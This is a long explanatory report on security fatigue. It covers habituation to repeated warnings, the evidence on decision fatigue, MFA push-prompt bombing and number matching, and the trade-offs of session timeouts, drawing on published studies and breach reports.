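Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that people who ignore security advice are making a sensible economic choice. In his abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice*, he writes that the advice protects people from the direct costs of attacks but imposes a far greater burden in effort. He also claims that all certificate errors, the browser warnings that a site may not be genuine, appear to be false alarms. If so, people who click through these warnings have correctly learned that they are false alarms.

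Herley's best-known example is phishing, in which a forged message or website tricks people into giving away their passwords. He calculated that if users spent even one minute a day checking web addresses, their time would be worth about a hundred times as much as all the money lost to phishing. A minute a day is about six hours a year, or about $90 per person at $15 an hour, so his estimate holds only if phishing costs the average user less than a dollar a year.

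One objection is that losses are low partly because people already take some care, and would rise if everyone stopped. Averages also obscure the few people who lose their savings. But Herley's argument is only that each additional precaution should prevent losses worth more than the effort it takes, so it doesn't require anyone to give up all precautions.

The argument is harder to apply to employees, because the person who makes the effort is not the one who suffers the loss. When an energy company worker emails restricted files to meet a deadline, the worker gets the benefit and the company bears most of the risk, so the choice can be rational for the worker even if it is bad for the company. Insisting on the rule can also be bad for the company, if a week's delay costs more than the likely breach. Kirlappos and his co-authors found that managers often tolerated shortcuts for this reason.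 Employees who take shortcuts may still care about security. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) reports Inglesant and Sasse's finding that users generally do care about security, but that strong security may not be feasible when it takes too much time or money.

Herley's account explains many shortcuts without invoking weariness. If it is right, a well-rested employee would also refuse to wait a week for permission. It explains less well why people neglect precautions that take little effort and are plainly worthwhile. Fatigue and calculation might work together. The NIST researchers concluded from their interviews that weariness affects how people weigh the burdens and benefits of following advice, and strengthens their belief that following it brings little benefit.

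### The trouble with decision fatigue

NIST attributed security fatigue to decision fatigue, which it said people develop when they have to make too many security decisions. Decision fatigue is the idea that making choices wears down the ability to make more. Much of its scientific support comes from research on ego depletion, the theory that self-control uses up a limited mental resource. In a typical experiment, people who have just done a task requiring self-control do worse on a second such task than people whose first task was easy.

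Large replications have mostly failed to find this effect. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) combined results from 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants, and found an average difference between the groups of 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Supporters of the theory objected that the first task had not been demanding enough. *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) then used different tasks, in 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants. Its main analysis found a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, also indistinguishable from zero. Vohs had done some of the original research supporting the theory, so it is hard to blame this result on hostile experimenters.

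These experiments lasted minutes, not months, and none of them involved security. They do not contradict people who say they are sick of passwords, but they remove much of the reason to think such people have run out of a mental resource that a night's sleep would restore. Reeves's attempt to show that mental tiredness leads to weak passwords, described earlier, also failed.

Decision fatigue is also a poor fit for logins, which rarely involve a choice. If the effect exists, it is more likely to matter for warnings and approval prompts.

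The concept of security fatigue does not depend on this theory. Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy (2021), in *When enough is enough*, define it as being tired of, and disillusioned with, an organisation's security requirements. That disillusionment, like the cynicism that Goel, Malik and Sinha describe, could build up over years of demands that seem pointless. Cynicism usually lasts longer than exhaustion, which can pass over a weekend.

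Most of this evidence comes from asking people about their feelings and behaviour. Someone who resents the rules may be more willing to admit breaking them, which would make fatigue and shortcuts appear more closely linked than they are. There is good evidence that many people are tired of security demands and that people under pressure take shortcuts they know to be risky, but much weaker evidence that the fatigue causes the shortcuts.

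An employer could test these explanations by halving the number of logins for a randomly chosen group of staff and changing no other rule. If people judge each rule on its own merits, as Herley's argument implies, the group should stop getting around timeouts but keep using unencrypted drives as often as before. If people have a compliance budget, they should also use encrypted drives more often, because they have effort to spare. If the problem is cynicism built up over years, neither habit should change much in the first few weeks.

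## How does repetition make people stop reading a security message?

Employees can miss a warning because they have seen it too often, even if they have time to read it and don't resent security. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested this in *Your Attention Please* (2013) with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw the same dialog box many times in quick succession, and then its text changed. Only 14% recognised the change immediately, according to a review by Vance and colleagues. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo and others compared four levels of exposure and found that showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed the change immediately to about a third.

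Both experiments took place in a single sitting, so cynicism built up over years of security demands is an unlikely explanation. Haste is a better explanation, since people paid per task have a reason to hurry. The results also don't show whether participants had stopped looking at the dialog or had just learned where to click.

### Why a repeated message fades

Psychologists have studied habituation since the early twentieth century. Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, report that researchers have long agreed on nine or ten regularities but not on what explains them. Several of these matter for security messages. The response to a repeated stimulus usually falls quickly at first and then levels off. It falls faster when the repetitions are close together or the stimulus is weak. It recovers at least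 partly if the stimulus stops for a while, but over several rounds of repetition and rest it falls sooner each time.

The explanation that best fits a warning comes from the Russian physiologist Evgeni Sokolov. Turatto, in *Habituation (of attentional capture) is not what you think it is*, describes it alongside two rival theories. Applied to a warning, it works like this:

1. A new warning appears, and the person's attention turns to it. The brain forms a model of what it looked like and when it came.
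2. When another message appears, the brain compares it with what the model predicts.
3. If the two match, the brain inhibits the turn of attention. This inhibition builds up with each repetition.
4. If they don't match, because the message has a new colour or comes at an unexpected moment, attention turns to it again.

The model stores past stimuli and also predicts the next one. Turatto and a colleague repeatedly showed people a distracting flash at a fixed time in a visual task, until it distracted them less. When the same flash came about a second later than usual, it fully captured their attention again.

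Vance and colleagues attribute the comparison with a mental model to Groves and Thompson (1970), but *Habituation* proposed something simpler. In its theory, repetition sets off two independent processes, one that weakens the response and one that strengthens it, and the behaviour we see is the combined result. As Turatto explains, the weakening occurs because nerve cells pass on less of the signal each time, and it wears off when the stimulus stops. This process does not require the brain to predict the stimulus.

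Theories differ on what makes people pay less attention to a repeated message. In Groves and Thompson's theory, the number and spacing of repetitions should be enough to predict the decline, while in Sokolov's it also depends on how strongly people expect the message. Turatto and another colleague compared flashes that appeared in a large share of trials with ones that appeared in a small share. The distraction caused by the common flashes declined more, even when both kinds appeared equally often per minute. If people respond to security messages the same way, their attention to a dialog that accompanies every download will decline faster than their attention to one that accompanies a tenth of downloads, even if they see both five times a day.

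A third theory, by the American psychologist Allan Wagner, gives the clearest account of recovery. It holds that a stimulus has less effect while a trace of its last appearance is still in short-term memory. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues simulated this by treating the memory of a stimulus as a large set of elements. Each time the stimulus appears, it activates 80% of the elements that are at rest. At every step in time, 10% of the active elements enter a refractory state, in which the stimulus cannot reactivate them, and 2% of the refractory ones return to rest. After *k* steps, the refractory share is

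0.98ᵏ − 0.9ᵏ

At 32 steps this is 49%, so when the stimulus appears again, about 41% of the elements become active, roughly half as many as the first time. After 250 steps nearly all the elements have recovered. The steps don't correspond to seconds or hours, so an employer can't use the simulation to decide how far apart to space its warnings.

Wagner also thought that people come to associate a stimulus with its surroundings, so habituation that lasts for days should be strongest where it developed. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that this is sometimes true. In one of Turatto's experiments, a new background image made a familiar distraction fully distracting again. People in an unfamiliar laboratory may therefore read warnings more carefully than they would at their own desks.

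Most of Turatto's evidence comes from flashes that participants had good reason to ignore, whereas people are supposed to evaluate a warning. He cites a model in which repetition leads to habituation unless the person deliberately pays attention. Vance and his co-authors tested this fairly directly by asking people to judge every warning they saw.

### Five days in a scanner

In their first experiment, 15 participants aged 19 to 29 lay in a brain scanner at the same time each day for five days. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each: 160 of security warnings and 100 of ordinary software screens. Twenty warnings appeared four times a day in identical form. Another 20 appeared four times a day in four different versions: with a warning symbol, on a red background, with a jiggling motion, and growing larger on the screen.

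Participants pressed a button to rate the severity of each image. They responded 99.8% of the time and rated the warnings as more severe than the ordinary screens, so they were probably not pressing at random. Each day's images also included 20 new software screens. A tired person would respond less to every image, including the new screens, so the researchers could use those screens to distinguish habituation from fatigue.

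Activity in the brain regions that process images fell as participants saw a warning repeatedly during the day. Eye tracking showed a similar decline over the week. Their eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth, a drop of 19%. The total time their gaze was at rest fell by 11%, from 2.35 to 2.08 seconds.

Attention recovered only partly overnight. Each repetition of a warning within a day reduced the number of points participants looked at by about 0.25, so three repetitions reduced it by about 0.76. By the next morning, participants had regained 0.37, about half of what they had lost. Measured by the time their gaze was at rest, they regained about a third. The eye-tracking data also suggest that recovery weakened over the week. The scans showed clear recovery on days two to four and none on day five, although a direct test for weakening found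 no significant trend.

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, stress that the decline begins early, with a dramatic drop at the second exposure. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, had already found such a drop in a single session. The two teams overlap, and the five days of scans also appear in the 2018 paper, so those scans do not independently confirm its findings.

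Vance, Kirwan and their co-authors conclude that the root cause of habituation is an involuntary response of the brain, "rather than willful carelessness on the part of users." The scanner results show that attention declines even in people who are following instructions, but they don't rule out carelessness at work, where ignoring a warning saves time. Participants in the scanner had nothing to gain or lose, and they saw 160 warnings in a quarter of an hour, which few people do. They were also still looking at the warnings on the last day, when their eyes stopped at seven points in three seconds. Whether that is enough to catch a dangerous request depends on what they need to read.

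### Three weeks of app permissions

In the second experiment, Vance and colleagues tested this on people's own phones. They built an Android app store and recruited 134 students, telling them the store had no connection with the research team. Each weekday for three weeks, participants had to choose three of ten little-known apps, install them and rank them. Before each download, the store listed the permissions the app requested.

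Four permissions were off limits: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling web-browsing data. Participants had to pass a quiz on these before they started. The instructions warned that apps with these permissions could harm participants' phones, and that students who reviewed too many of them might lose their course credit. The researchers had actually checked the apps and made up the risky permissions.

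One group saw a warning that always looked the same, while the other saw one whose appearance changed every time. In both groups the list of permissions varied from app to app, so the only way to spot a risky app was to read the list.

The analysis covers the 102 students who took part for at least seven days. They saw 7,248 warnings, an average of 4.74 each per weekday, and 2,695 of them contained a risky permission. Over the three weeks, the share of risky apps that participants refused fell from 87% to 64%. The share started at 87% with both kinds of warning, and fell to 55% with unchanging warnings and 76% with changing ones. Participants still knew which permissions were dangerous, and at the end they rated their concern about the risky ones at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones.

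Habituation is not the only possible cause. Installing a risky app never did any harm, so participants may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. Vance and colleagues reply that risky apps were equally harmless in the group with changing warnings, which kept refusing most of them. Their reply is convincing for the 21-point gap between the groups at the end, but some of the 11-point decline in the group with changing warnings could still reflect a reasonable conclusion that the apps were safe.

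Refusing an app also took effort, because the participant then had to find another. Someone who did this every day for three weeks might become less willing to comply, as the compliance budget predicts. Both groups had to make this effort, so it explains their shared decline better than the difference between them.

The 32 people who dropped out may also have skewed the results. Of those who stayed, 55 saw unchanging warnings and 47 saw changing ones. If the changing warnings drove away the more impatient participants, those left in that group would have been more careful than average.

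### How much each warning matters

The researchers fitted a logistic model, which estimates how the odds of refusing a risky app changed with each warning. The odds are the chance of refusal divided by the chance of acceptance, and the model works with their natural logarithm, *L*. If *n* is the number of warnings a participant has already seen, then

*L* = 2.082 − 0.027*n* for unchanging warnings

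*L* = 2.320 − 0.012*n* for changing warnings

The predicted chance of refusal is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᴸ). These equations omit the full model's separate term for the extra effect of a rest. At 4.74 warnings a day, participants saw about 71 in three weeks, so *n* = 70 is near the end of the experiment.

| | Unchanging warnings | Changing warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted refusals, first warning | 89% | 91% |
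| Predicted refusals after 35 warnings | 76% | 87% |
| Predicted refusals after 70 warnings | 55% | 81% |
| Observed refusals at the start | 87% | 87% |
| Observed refusals after three weeks | 55% | 76% |

The predictions are for a typical participant with the recovery term set to zero, so they may differ from the observed rates. The starting difference between 89% and 91% is too small to distinguish from chance.

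Each unchanging warning reduces the odds of refusal by about 2.7%, and each changing one by about 1.2%. At these rates, the odds halve after about 26 unchanging warnings or 58 changing ones. The size of the advantage of changing warnings is uncertain. Within the margin of error, refusals could decline four-fifths as fast with changing warnings as with unchanging ones, or hardly at all.

A rest of at least a day more than doubled the estimated odds that a participant would refuse the next risky app. For someone who had seen 70 unchanging warnings, it would raise the predicted chance of refusal from 55% to about 70%. But this estimate is shaky. The researchers used a one-sided significance test, which counts only evidence in the direction they expected. Under a two-sided test, the probability that an effect this large would arise by chance is about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

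In the model, the number of warnings, their appearance and the rests together account for about 10% of the variation in refusals. Adding stable differences between participants raises this to 35%. A company that wanted to know who would miss a risky request would therefore learn more from each person's record than from the number of warnings they had seen.

The equations are unreliable far beyond 70 warnings. They predict that someone who had seen 150 unchanging warnings would refuse only 12% of risky apps, but habituation usually levels off, which the equations don't account for. They also can't separate the effect of more warnings from that of more time, because participants saw similar numbers of warnings each day. To separate the two, researchers would have to show some people five warnings a day and others twenty over the same three weeks.

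### Making a familiar message look new

If a mismatch with the brain's model restores attention, changing a warning's appearance should keep people looking. In the scanner experiment, warnings that changed appearance held attention moderately better than warnings that stayed the same. The number of points at which participants' eyes stopped fell about a third more slowly within a day and about a fifth more slowly across the whole week. Changing the warnings did not improve overnight recovery by any measure.

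In the app store, the difference in behaviour was larger. One reason may be that the researchers tried to keep the warnings novel. They designed 16 versions, half of them animated, and gave each participant a new set of four every four days. By the end, a typical participant had seen each version only four or five times. An employer who used the same 16 versions for a year could not expect them to stay novel, and a three-week experiment cannot show how soon they would lose their novelty.

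Every participant in this group noticed that the warnings changed. The changes may have worked by making people look again, which would fit the theory, or by reminding them of the instructions they had agreed to follow. The field experiment did not track eye movements, so its results fit either explanation.

Another approach is to stop people from dismissing a message with a practised movement. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón (2007) tested a warning that put its buttons in random positions. Vance and colleagues report that people in risky situations ignored it less often than a conventional warning. Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón credited reduced habituation but did not measure it. A simpler explanation is that people had to look for the right button, which would interrupt an automatic response even if the warning no longer caught their attention. People can find a button without reading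 the text above it, so such a design works only if they read while they search.

### How one message can wear out another

Habituation can also spread from one stimulus to similar ones, which psychologists call generalisation. A person could then be partly habituated to a security warning before seeing it. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users who received an average of nearly 26 notifications a day, mostly unrelated to security. If important warnings look and behave like other notifications, people could keep ignoring them even after an employer reduces their number.

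Several laboratory studies are consistent with the idea that seeing one kind of security message makes people pay less attention to other kinds. Sunshine and colleagues (2009) found that participants remembered how they had answered earlier warnings and gave the same answers to new ones, even when the risk was different. In an experiment by Krol and colleagues (2012), 81% of participants ignored a warning about a download, and 56% of these later blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. But people often cannot tell why they missed something, and "I see these all the time" is a convenient excuse. Neither study measured whether seeing one kind of message reduced attention to another.

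Experiments on visual distraction suggest that habituation spreads to new stimuli only within limits, which depend on what people have learned. Turatto found that a flash of light people had grown used to drew their eyes again when its colour changed. Other researchers found that, after suitable training, people could ignore new distractions as well as familiar ones. This could cause trouble for warnings that change their appearance, because someone who sees enough versions may learn to ignore new ones too.

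### What differs when the message is a login

On a login screen, people are more likely to stop noticing the details around the password box than the box itself. Vance and colleagues describe habituation as filtering out stimuli that have not led to relevant outcomes. The password box always leads to a relevant outcome, but the site's address and the name of the program making the request hardly ever matter. The bank customers who typed their passwords when their chosen picture was missing behaved consistently with this explanation, but that experiment did not measure attention.

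More frequent logins could also make typing the password more automatic, but the experiments with warnings bear only on the fading.

The students' numbers don't transfer directly to workplace logins either. The NIST employees authenticated about 23 times a day and would reach 70 authentications in just over three days, but it doesn't follow that they would then fall for nearly half of all forged login pages. In the app store, 37% of the warnings contained a risky permission, so participants had good reason to keep reading, whereas almost every login prompt at work is genuine. If expectation drives habituation, as Sokolov believed, people should pay even less attention to the details of a login than the students paid to the permissions.

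The app warnings are a closer match for push prompts and for the approval prompts of AI agents.

Changing the appearance of a login page, unlike changing a warning, can also make forged pages harder to recognise, because people spot them partly by noticing that they look wrong. A bank that redesigned its login page every few days might get customers to look more closely, but it would teach them that entering a password on an unfamiliar page is normal.

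## Do people approve login requests they did not make?

If a stranger had used the accounts clerk's password to try to log in to the payroll site, the clerk's phone would have shown much the same request as when she logged in herself. A push prompt protects her account only if she rejects the requests she did not make.

### What the phone displays

A plain push prompt names the service the user is supposedly logging in to. Many prompts also give the approximate location of the login and its IP address, the number that identifies a computer's internet connection. Some designs let people approve straight from the notification, while others make them open it and see these details first. If nobody answers in time, the service refuses the login.

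Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues (2021), in *Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications*, pointed out that nothing on a plain prompt ties it to a particular login in a particular browser. Someone who logs in and receives two prompts can tell them apart only by details such as the city and IP address. These are weak evidence, because a stranger's login from the same city shows the same city name, and few people know their own IP address. LastPass's prompts gave no details. The researchers also tried five commercial services, including Duo and Facebook, and all five accepted nearly simultaneous logins and sent a prompt for each.

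An employee used to needless login boxes, like those from NIST's faulty smart-card software, may also mistake an unexpected push prompt for another glitch. Such a prompt is usually more serious, because most services send one only after someone has entered the correct password. With passwordless login, however, a username is enough to trigger one.

### Three routes to a wrong approval

A person can approve a login request they did not make because they mistake it for their own. They can also approve it out of habit, after approving hundreds of genuine requests, without considering whether they are logging in. Or they can know something is wrong and approve it anyway to stop a flood of requests. Security staff call such a flood "prompt bombing" or "MFA fatigue". MFA stands for multi-factor authentication, which requires more than one kind of proof of identity.

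People can approve a false login request out of habit, because they give in to a flood of requests, or because they mistake it for their own. Only the first two depend on repetition. The habit develops over months of genuine requests, while a flood consists of false ones and may last less than an hour. An employer that halved the number of genuine logins might weaken the habit, but an attacker could still send just as many false requests.

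Field reports rarely separate these routes. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes attackers sending hundreds of prompts in a short time. The user may then approve one by accident, out of annoyance, or in the belief that it is legitimate. All three look the same in a login record unless someone checks the timing. An approval seconds after the user's own login suggests a mistake, and one that follows thirty refusals suggests that the user gave in. An approval of a single request when the user was not logging in to anything is the most likely to have come from habit.

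### False requests during a real login

Jubur and colleagues tested the first route by sending false requests at the same time as real logins. Their 20 participants were mostly aged 25 to 34, and all had or were working towards a degree. Each logged in 32 times on a laboratory computer and received the prompts on an Android phone. The researchers explained what push prompts were for, advised participants to check the login details, and told them they could deny or ignore anything that looked wrong. They did not mention that they were studying an attack.

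Sixteen of the logins each produced one genuine prompt. In the other 16, two prompts from a simulated attacker who already had the password appeared above the genuine one. The attack succeeded if the participant approved either false prompt. In half of these logins, the false prompts showed the same location and IP address as the genuine one, and in the other half both details were completely different.

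Participants approved 98.4% of the genuine requests. The attack succeeded in 82.7% of the logins that included false requests. Its success rate was 98.7% when the details matched and 68.2% when they differed.

The 98.7% figure is poor evidence of carelessness, because even a careful person could not tell which of three identical prompts was the right one. Someone who approved one at random would choose a false one two times in three. The safe response was to deny all three, but that would also have blocked the login that the researchers had asked for. The 68.2% figure is more informative, because participants in those logins could have spotted the false requests by reading the details.

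Many participants did not read the login requests. When the design let them answer straight from the notification, they gave 59% of their answers that way during attacks. Jubur and colleagues point to the other 41% as a sign of diligence. They also note that participants took longer to respond during attacks, 14.0 seconds on average compared with 10.7, but three prompts take longer to deal with than one.

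Nineteen of the 20 participants said afterwards that they had seen several prompts for a single login. Eight of those had no idea why, seven thought the system had generated the extra prompts, and only four suspected an attack. Most participants therefore noticed something odd, whereas habituation would predict that they overlooked it.

The researchers calculated that an attacker whose details did not match would succeed about 90% of the time with two attempts and 97% with three:

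1 − (1 − 0.682)² ≈ 90%

1 − (1 − 0.682)³ ≈ 97%

They did not measure this, and the formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success with every person. Their results contradict that assumption. When the details differed, four participants never approved a false request and nine always did. Because of those four, the success rate among these 20 people would not have risen above 80%, however often the attacker tried. The averages imply that the remaining seven approved a false request about two times in three, which would put the success rate at about 79% after three attempts.

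The experiment's other limits could have raised or lowered the number of false approvals. Participants were pretending that the account was theirs, so they had nothing to lose. But half of their logins were attacked, far more than people face at work, which should have made them more suspicious. Participants also logged in 32 times in about 20 minutes, and Jubur and colleagues acknowledge that this may have caused some short-term habituation. The researchers did not report whether people approved more false requests towards the end, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of confusion.

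### Unexpected requests at work

Alex Weinert, then Microsoft's director of identity security, gave a much lower figure for ordinary users. In *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, Weinert (2022) wrote that about 1% of users who receive a simple approval request accept it on the first try. Simple requests include push prompts, text messages and automated phone calls that don't require the user to enter anything from the login screen. Weinert did not say how many people Microsoft studied or how it studied them.

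Timing probably accounts for most of the gap between 1% and the laboratory rates. When a request arrives while someone is reading or eating lunch, they have no login of their own to confuse it with, and many people will not see it before it expires.

Coincidence could explain part of the 1%. A login in the laboratory took about 30 seconds, so someone who completes ten push logins at that speed in an eight-hour day spends five minutes on them, or 1% of the day. A false request sent at a random moment would then have a 1% chance of arriving during a real login, when people approve most of the requests they see. For someone with two push logins a day, the chance is only 0.2%, and routine or confusion would have to explain the rest of the 1%.

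At an approval rate of 1%, an attacker with a thousand stolen passwords could expect to get into about ten accounts by sending one login request per account. That rate is close to the click rate in simulated phishing, where companies send their own staff fake malicious emails. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, gives a median click rate of 1.4% across 8,395 campaigns.

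The approval rate for a first request doesn't reliably predict how people will respond to many requests in a row. If each request had an independent 1% chance of being approved, there would be a 63% chance that at least one in a hundred was approved. But refusing one request may make people more alert to the next, or repeated requests may wear them down. Neither Weinert nor CISA gives a success rate for the tenth request or the hundredth.

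### What happened at Uber

The best-known case is the breach of Uber in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), an attacker probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web and then tried repeatedly to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor a request to approve the login, which at first kept the attacker out, but the contractor eventually accepted one. The attacker then reached several other employees' accounts, downloaded internal messages and information from a finance tool, and posted a message to the whole company.

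People often cite this as a case of someone giving in to a flood of requests, but Uber did not say how many there were or why the contractor accepted one. Dark Reading, a security news site, reported that the attacker had also posed as technical support on WhatsApp and told the contractor to accept the prompt. If so, the contractor may not have been worn down or acting by reflex. The flood would have made the story believable, since someone whose phone keeps buzzing has good reason to expect support to contact them.

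The contractor's refusals could have served as a warning. CISA advises organisations to investigate denied push requests, because a denial may mean someone else has the user's password. Refusing a request stops that one login, but the attacker can keep trying until the password changes. Weinert recommended that the system automatically require a new password when a risky login fails at the approval step.

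### How common prompt bombing is

Prompt bombing accounted for 14% of social engineering incidents, in which attackers deceive or pressure people, and phishing for 57%, according to the internet security company DomainTools's account of the 2025 edition of Verizon's report. The text of the 2026 edition's chapter on social engineering focuses on phishing, phone calls and fake help desks, and does not state a share for prompt bombing.

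The 14% is a share of social engineering incidents, so it can't be reliably converted into a share of all breaches. The cover chart of Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) puts social engineering at 17% of breaches, and 14% of 17% is about 2.4%, but that figure is wrong if prompt bombing leads to a breach more or less often than phishing does. Many incidents never become breaches. In the 2026 edition, where social engineering makes up 16% of breaches, Verizon counted 5,302 social engineering incidents and confirmed that data had got out in 3,814 of them.

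The 14% also reflects what attackers do more than how people respond. If an employee refuses repeated login requests and never mentions them, the attack is unlikely to be counted, so the figure cannot show how likely a given employee is to approve one.

### Comparing codes

One remedy is to display a code on both the login screen and the phone, and ask the user to approve only if the two match. The code links the prompt to a specific login, which a plain prompt does not. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025), in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, tested this with 65 participants, most of them under 35. Each completed 24 logins, half on a desktop computer with the phone beside it and half entirely on the phone. The codes did not match in half of each set. They had four or six characters, and mismatched codes were clearly different. In the researchers' illustration,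 the computer displays L1BO and the phone displays JX0E.

Participants approved 97.1% of the logins with matching codes and 49.6% of those with mismatched codes. Longer codes did not significantly change either rate. The device did not affect how many mismatched logins people approved, but they approved slightly more of the matching ones when using the computer (98.5%) than when using only the phone (95.8%). Responses took 8.1 seconds on average, whether or not the codes matched.

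The researchers describe the detection rate as close to chance, but participants were not guessing. People who guessed would have approved matching and mismatched codes equally often. Suppose instead that participants compared the codes in a share *c* of logins, always refused a mismatch when they did, and otherwise approved at the usual rate. Then

0.971 × (1 − *c*) = 0.496

and *c* is about 49%. On this reading, people compared the codes about half the time. The averages fit equally well if half the participants always compared them and the other half never did, and an employer would want to know which. Training might help people who never compare, but it has less to offer those who know what to do and sometimes skip it.

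Participants described their own behavior more favorably, with about 72% saying they always or often checked the code. They may have exaggerated, or seen a mismatch and approved the login anyway. Nearly a fifth said they were unsure whether to approve or reject a request, and one thought that approving it "would not have made it easy to access my account".

Participants approved half of the logins the method was supposed to stop, yet 72% rated their confidence in its security at four or five out of five, and about half reported no difficulties with it. The most common complaint, from 21%, was difficulty comparing codes, particularly when they had to switch between apps on the phone.

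Codes may still be better than plain prompts. Participants refused about half of the false requests here, compared with about a third in the 2021 experiment when the login details differed. But the earlier participants faced three prompts at once and had different information to check, so comparing the two rates is not a fair test of the designs.

### Typing the number

Asking users to compare codes is a weak check because they can press "approve" without looking at the codes. The stricter form of number matching prevents this. The login screen displays a two-digit number, the user types it into the phone, and the service, rather than the user, checks that it matches.

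This blocks all three routes in their simplest form. Someone who receives an unexpected request has no number to type, so they cannot approve it by reflex or to make the prompts stop. Copying a number out of habit is safe even when a false request coincides with a real login. If the clerk's own screen displays 47 and she types 47 into the stranger's prompt, the service refuses it because the stranger's screen displays a different number.

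Some versions ask people to choose the right number from three on the phone. This is weaker than having them type the number, since a person who wants the prompts to stop can tap a number at random. The table gives the chance that someone who answers every false request at random will approve at least one, assuming typed numbers range from 00 to 99.

| Method | One request | Five requests | Ten requests |
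|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing one of three numbers | 33% | 87% | 98% |
| Typing a two-digit number | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Microsoft began requiring number matching for all Authenticator push prompts on 8 May 2023, according to a company notice reposted in *Microsoft Authenticator Enables Number Matching to Block MFA Fatigue Attacks*. Users with personal accounts could keep picking from three numbers for longer. Windows Report's *Microsoft Authenticator Now Requires Manual Number Entry for Personal Account Logins* describes the later switch to typing the number.

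Weinert claimed that number matching, combined with showing the app's name and the login's location, "eliminated MFA fatigue attacks when enabled" in studies at Microsoft's customers. He gave no figures, and Microsoft had an interest in the result. The claim is plausible for attacks that only flood the user with prompts, because the user has no number to enter, but it is less convincing when attackers also talk to their victims. Whoever persuaded Uber's contractor to accept a prompt could have sent the two-digit number in the same WhatsApp conversation.

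Microsoft has also reduced the number of false requests people see. Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Improved Authenticator Security to Thwart MFA Fatigue Attacks* reports that the company stopped showing suspicious requests as notifications, so users see them only if they open the app. Weinert said this had prevented more than six million notifications, most of them caused by hackers. He did not say how many of those requests users would otherwise have approved.

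A forged login page can still defeat number matching. Suppose the clerk enters her password on a page that imitates the payroll site, and the attacker uses the password to log in to the real site. The real site shows the attacker a number, which the attacker can display on the forged page. The clerk copies it into her phone as she does every morning, and because it matches, the service lets the attacker in. Copying the number requires her to read two digits on the screen but not to check the site's address. This is one reason CISA calls number matching an interim measure for organisations that cannot yet adopt phishing-resistant login methods.

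## Does asking people to log in more often improve security?

When people log in more often, a forged login page is harder to notice among the genuine ones. Shorter sessions are therefore worthwhile only if they stop attacks that longer sessions would allow, which depends on how the intruder gets in.

### An unattended computer

Re-authentication is best suited to stopping someone from using an unattended computer, since its stated purpose at NIST is to check that the user is still there. Suppose an accounts clerk goes to lunch for an hour without locking her screen, and a dishonest visitor reaches her desk at a random moment in that hour. If the computer locks after 15 minutes without input, the visitor has a 25% chance of finding it unlocked. A five-minute lock cuts this to 8%, but it would also lock more often while people are at their desks thinking, which NIST staff already complained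 about with a 15-minute lock.

An inactivity timeout protects an unattended computer only until someone else starts using it. After that, their typing keeps resetting the timer, and only an overall timeout can end the session.

If the clerk locks the screen when she gets up, the visitor has no chance of finding an open session, and the clerk faces no extra logins while she works. A sensor can lock the screen for her when she leaves, but if logging back in is slow, she may cover the sensor with a cup, as some hospital staff did. A screen lock also blocks access to every program at once. If five web services each made her log in hourly, she would log in 40 times in an eight-hour day, and the visitor might still find any of the five open.

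### A stolen session token

Malware or a forged login page can copy the session secret from a user's browser. The thief then uses the copy on another computer, and the service treats the thief as the user without asking for a password or phone confirmation. An older edition of NIST's guidelines warns that hijacking a session does as much damage as an authentication failure.

Forcing a new login at regular intervals limits the time the thief has. Let *T* be the interval and *a* the time the thief needs. If the theft is equally likely at every moment in the interval, the session has *T*/2 left on average. The thief succeeds if at least *a* is left, and the probability of that is

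1 − *a*/*T*

If *T* is shorter than *a*, the thief always fails. The table applies this to a five-minute job, such as changing a supplier's bank details, and to a 30-minute one, such as searching a mailbox.

| Interval between logins | Average time left | Five-minute job succeeds | 30-minute job succeeds | Logins in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4 hours | 99% | 94% | 1 |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 92% | 50% | 8 |
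| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 83% | 0% | 16 |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 67% | 0% | 32 |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 50% | 0% | 48 |

Requiring a login every 15 minutes instead of every hour quadruples the number of logins, but a thief who needs five minutes of access still succeeds two times out of three. At 10 to 15 seconds each, the 24 extra logins take four to six minutes a day, not counting any disruption to people's work. Short intervals are much more effective against attacks that take longer. If the harm grows steadily while the thief has access, shortening the interval also reduces the harm proportionally.

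The calculation assumes that the thief strikes at a random moment, works in one unbroken stretch and cannot get past the next login. These assumptions mostly make short sessions look more effective than they are. A forged login page captures the secret just as the session begins, with the whole interval left, so a five-minute job would succeed at every interval in the table. A thief who uses a script may need only ten seconds, and would then succeed 99% of the time even with logins every 15 minutes. A thief who can steal a second token gets another try, and two independent attempts with a 67% chance each give an 89% chance that at least one succeeds.

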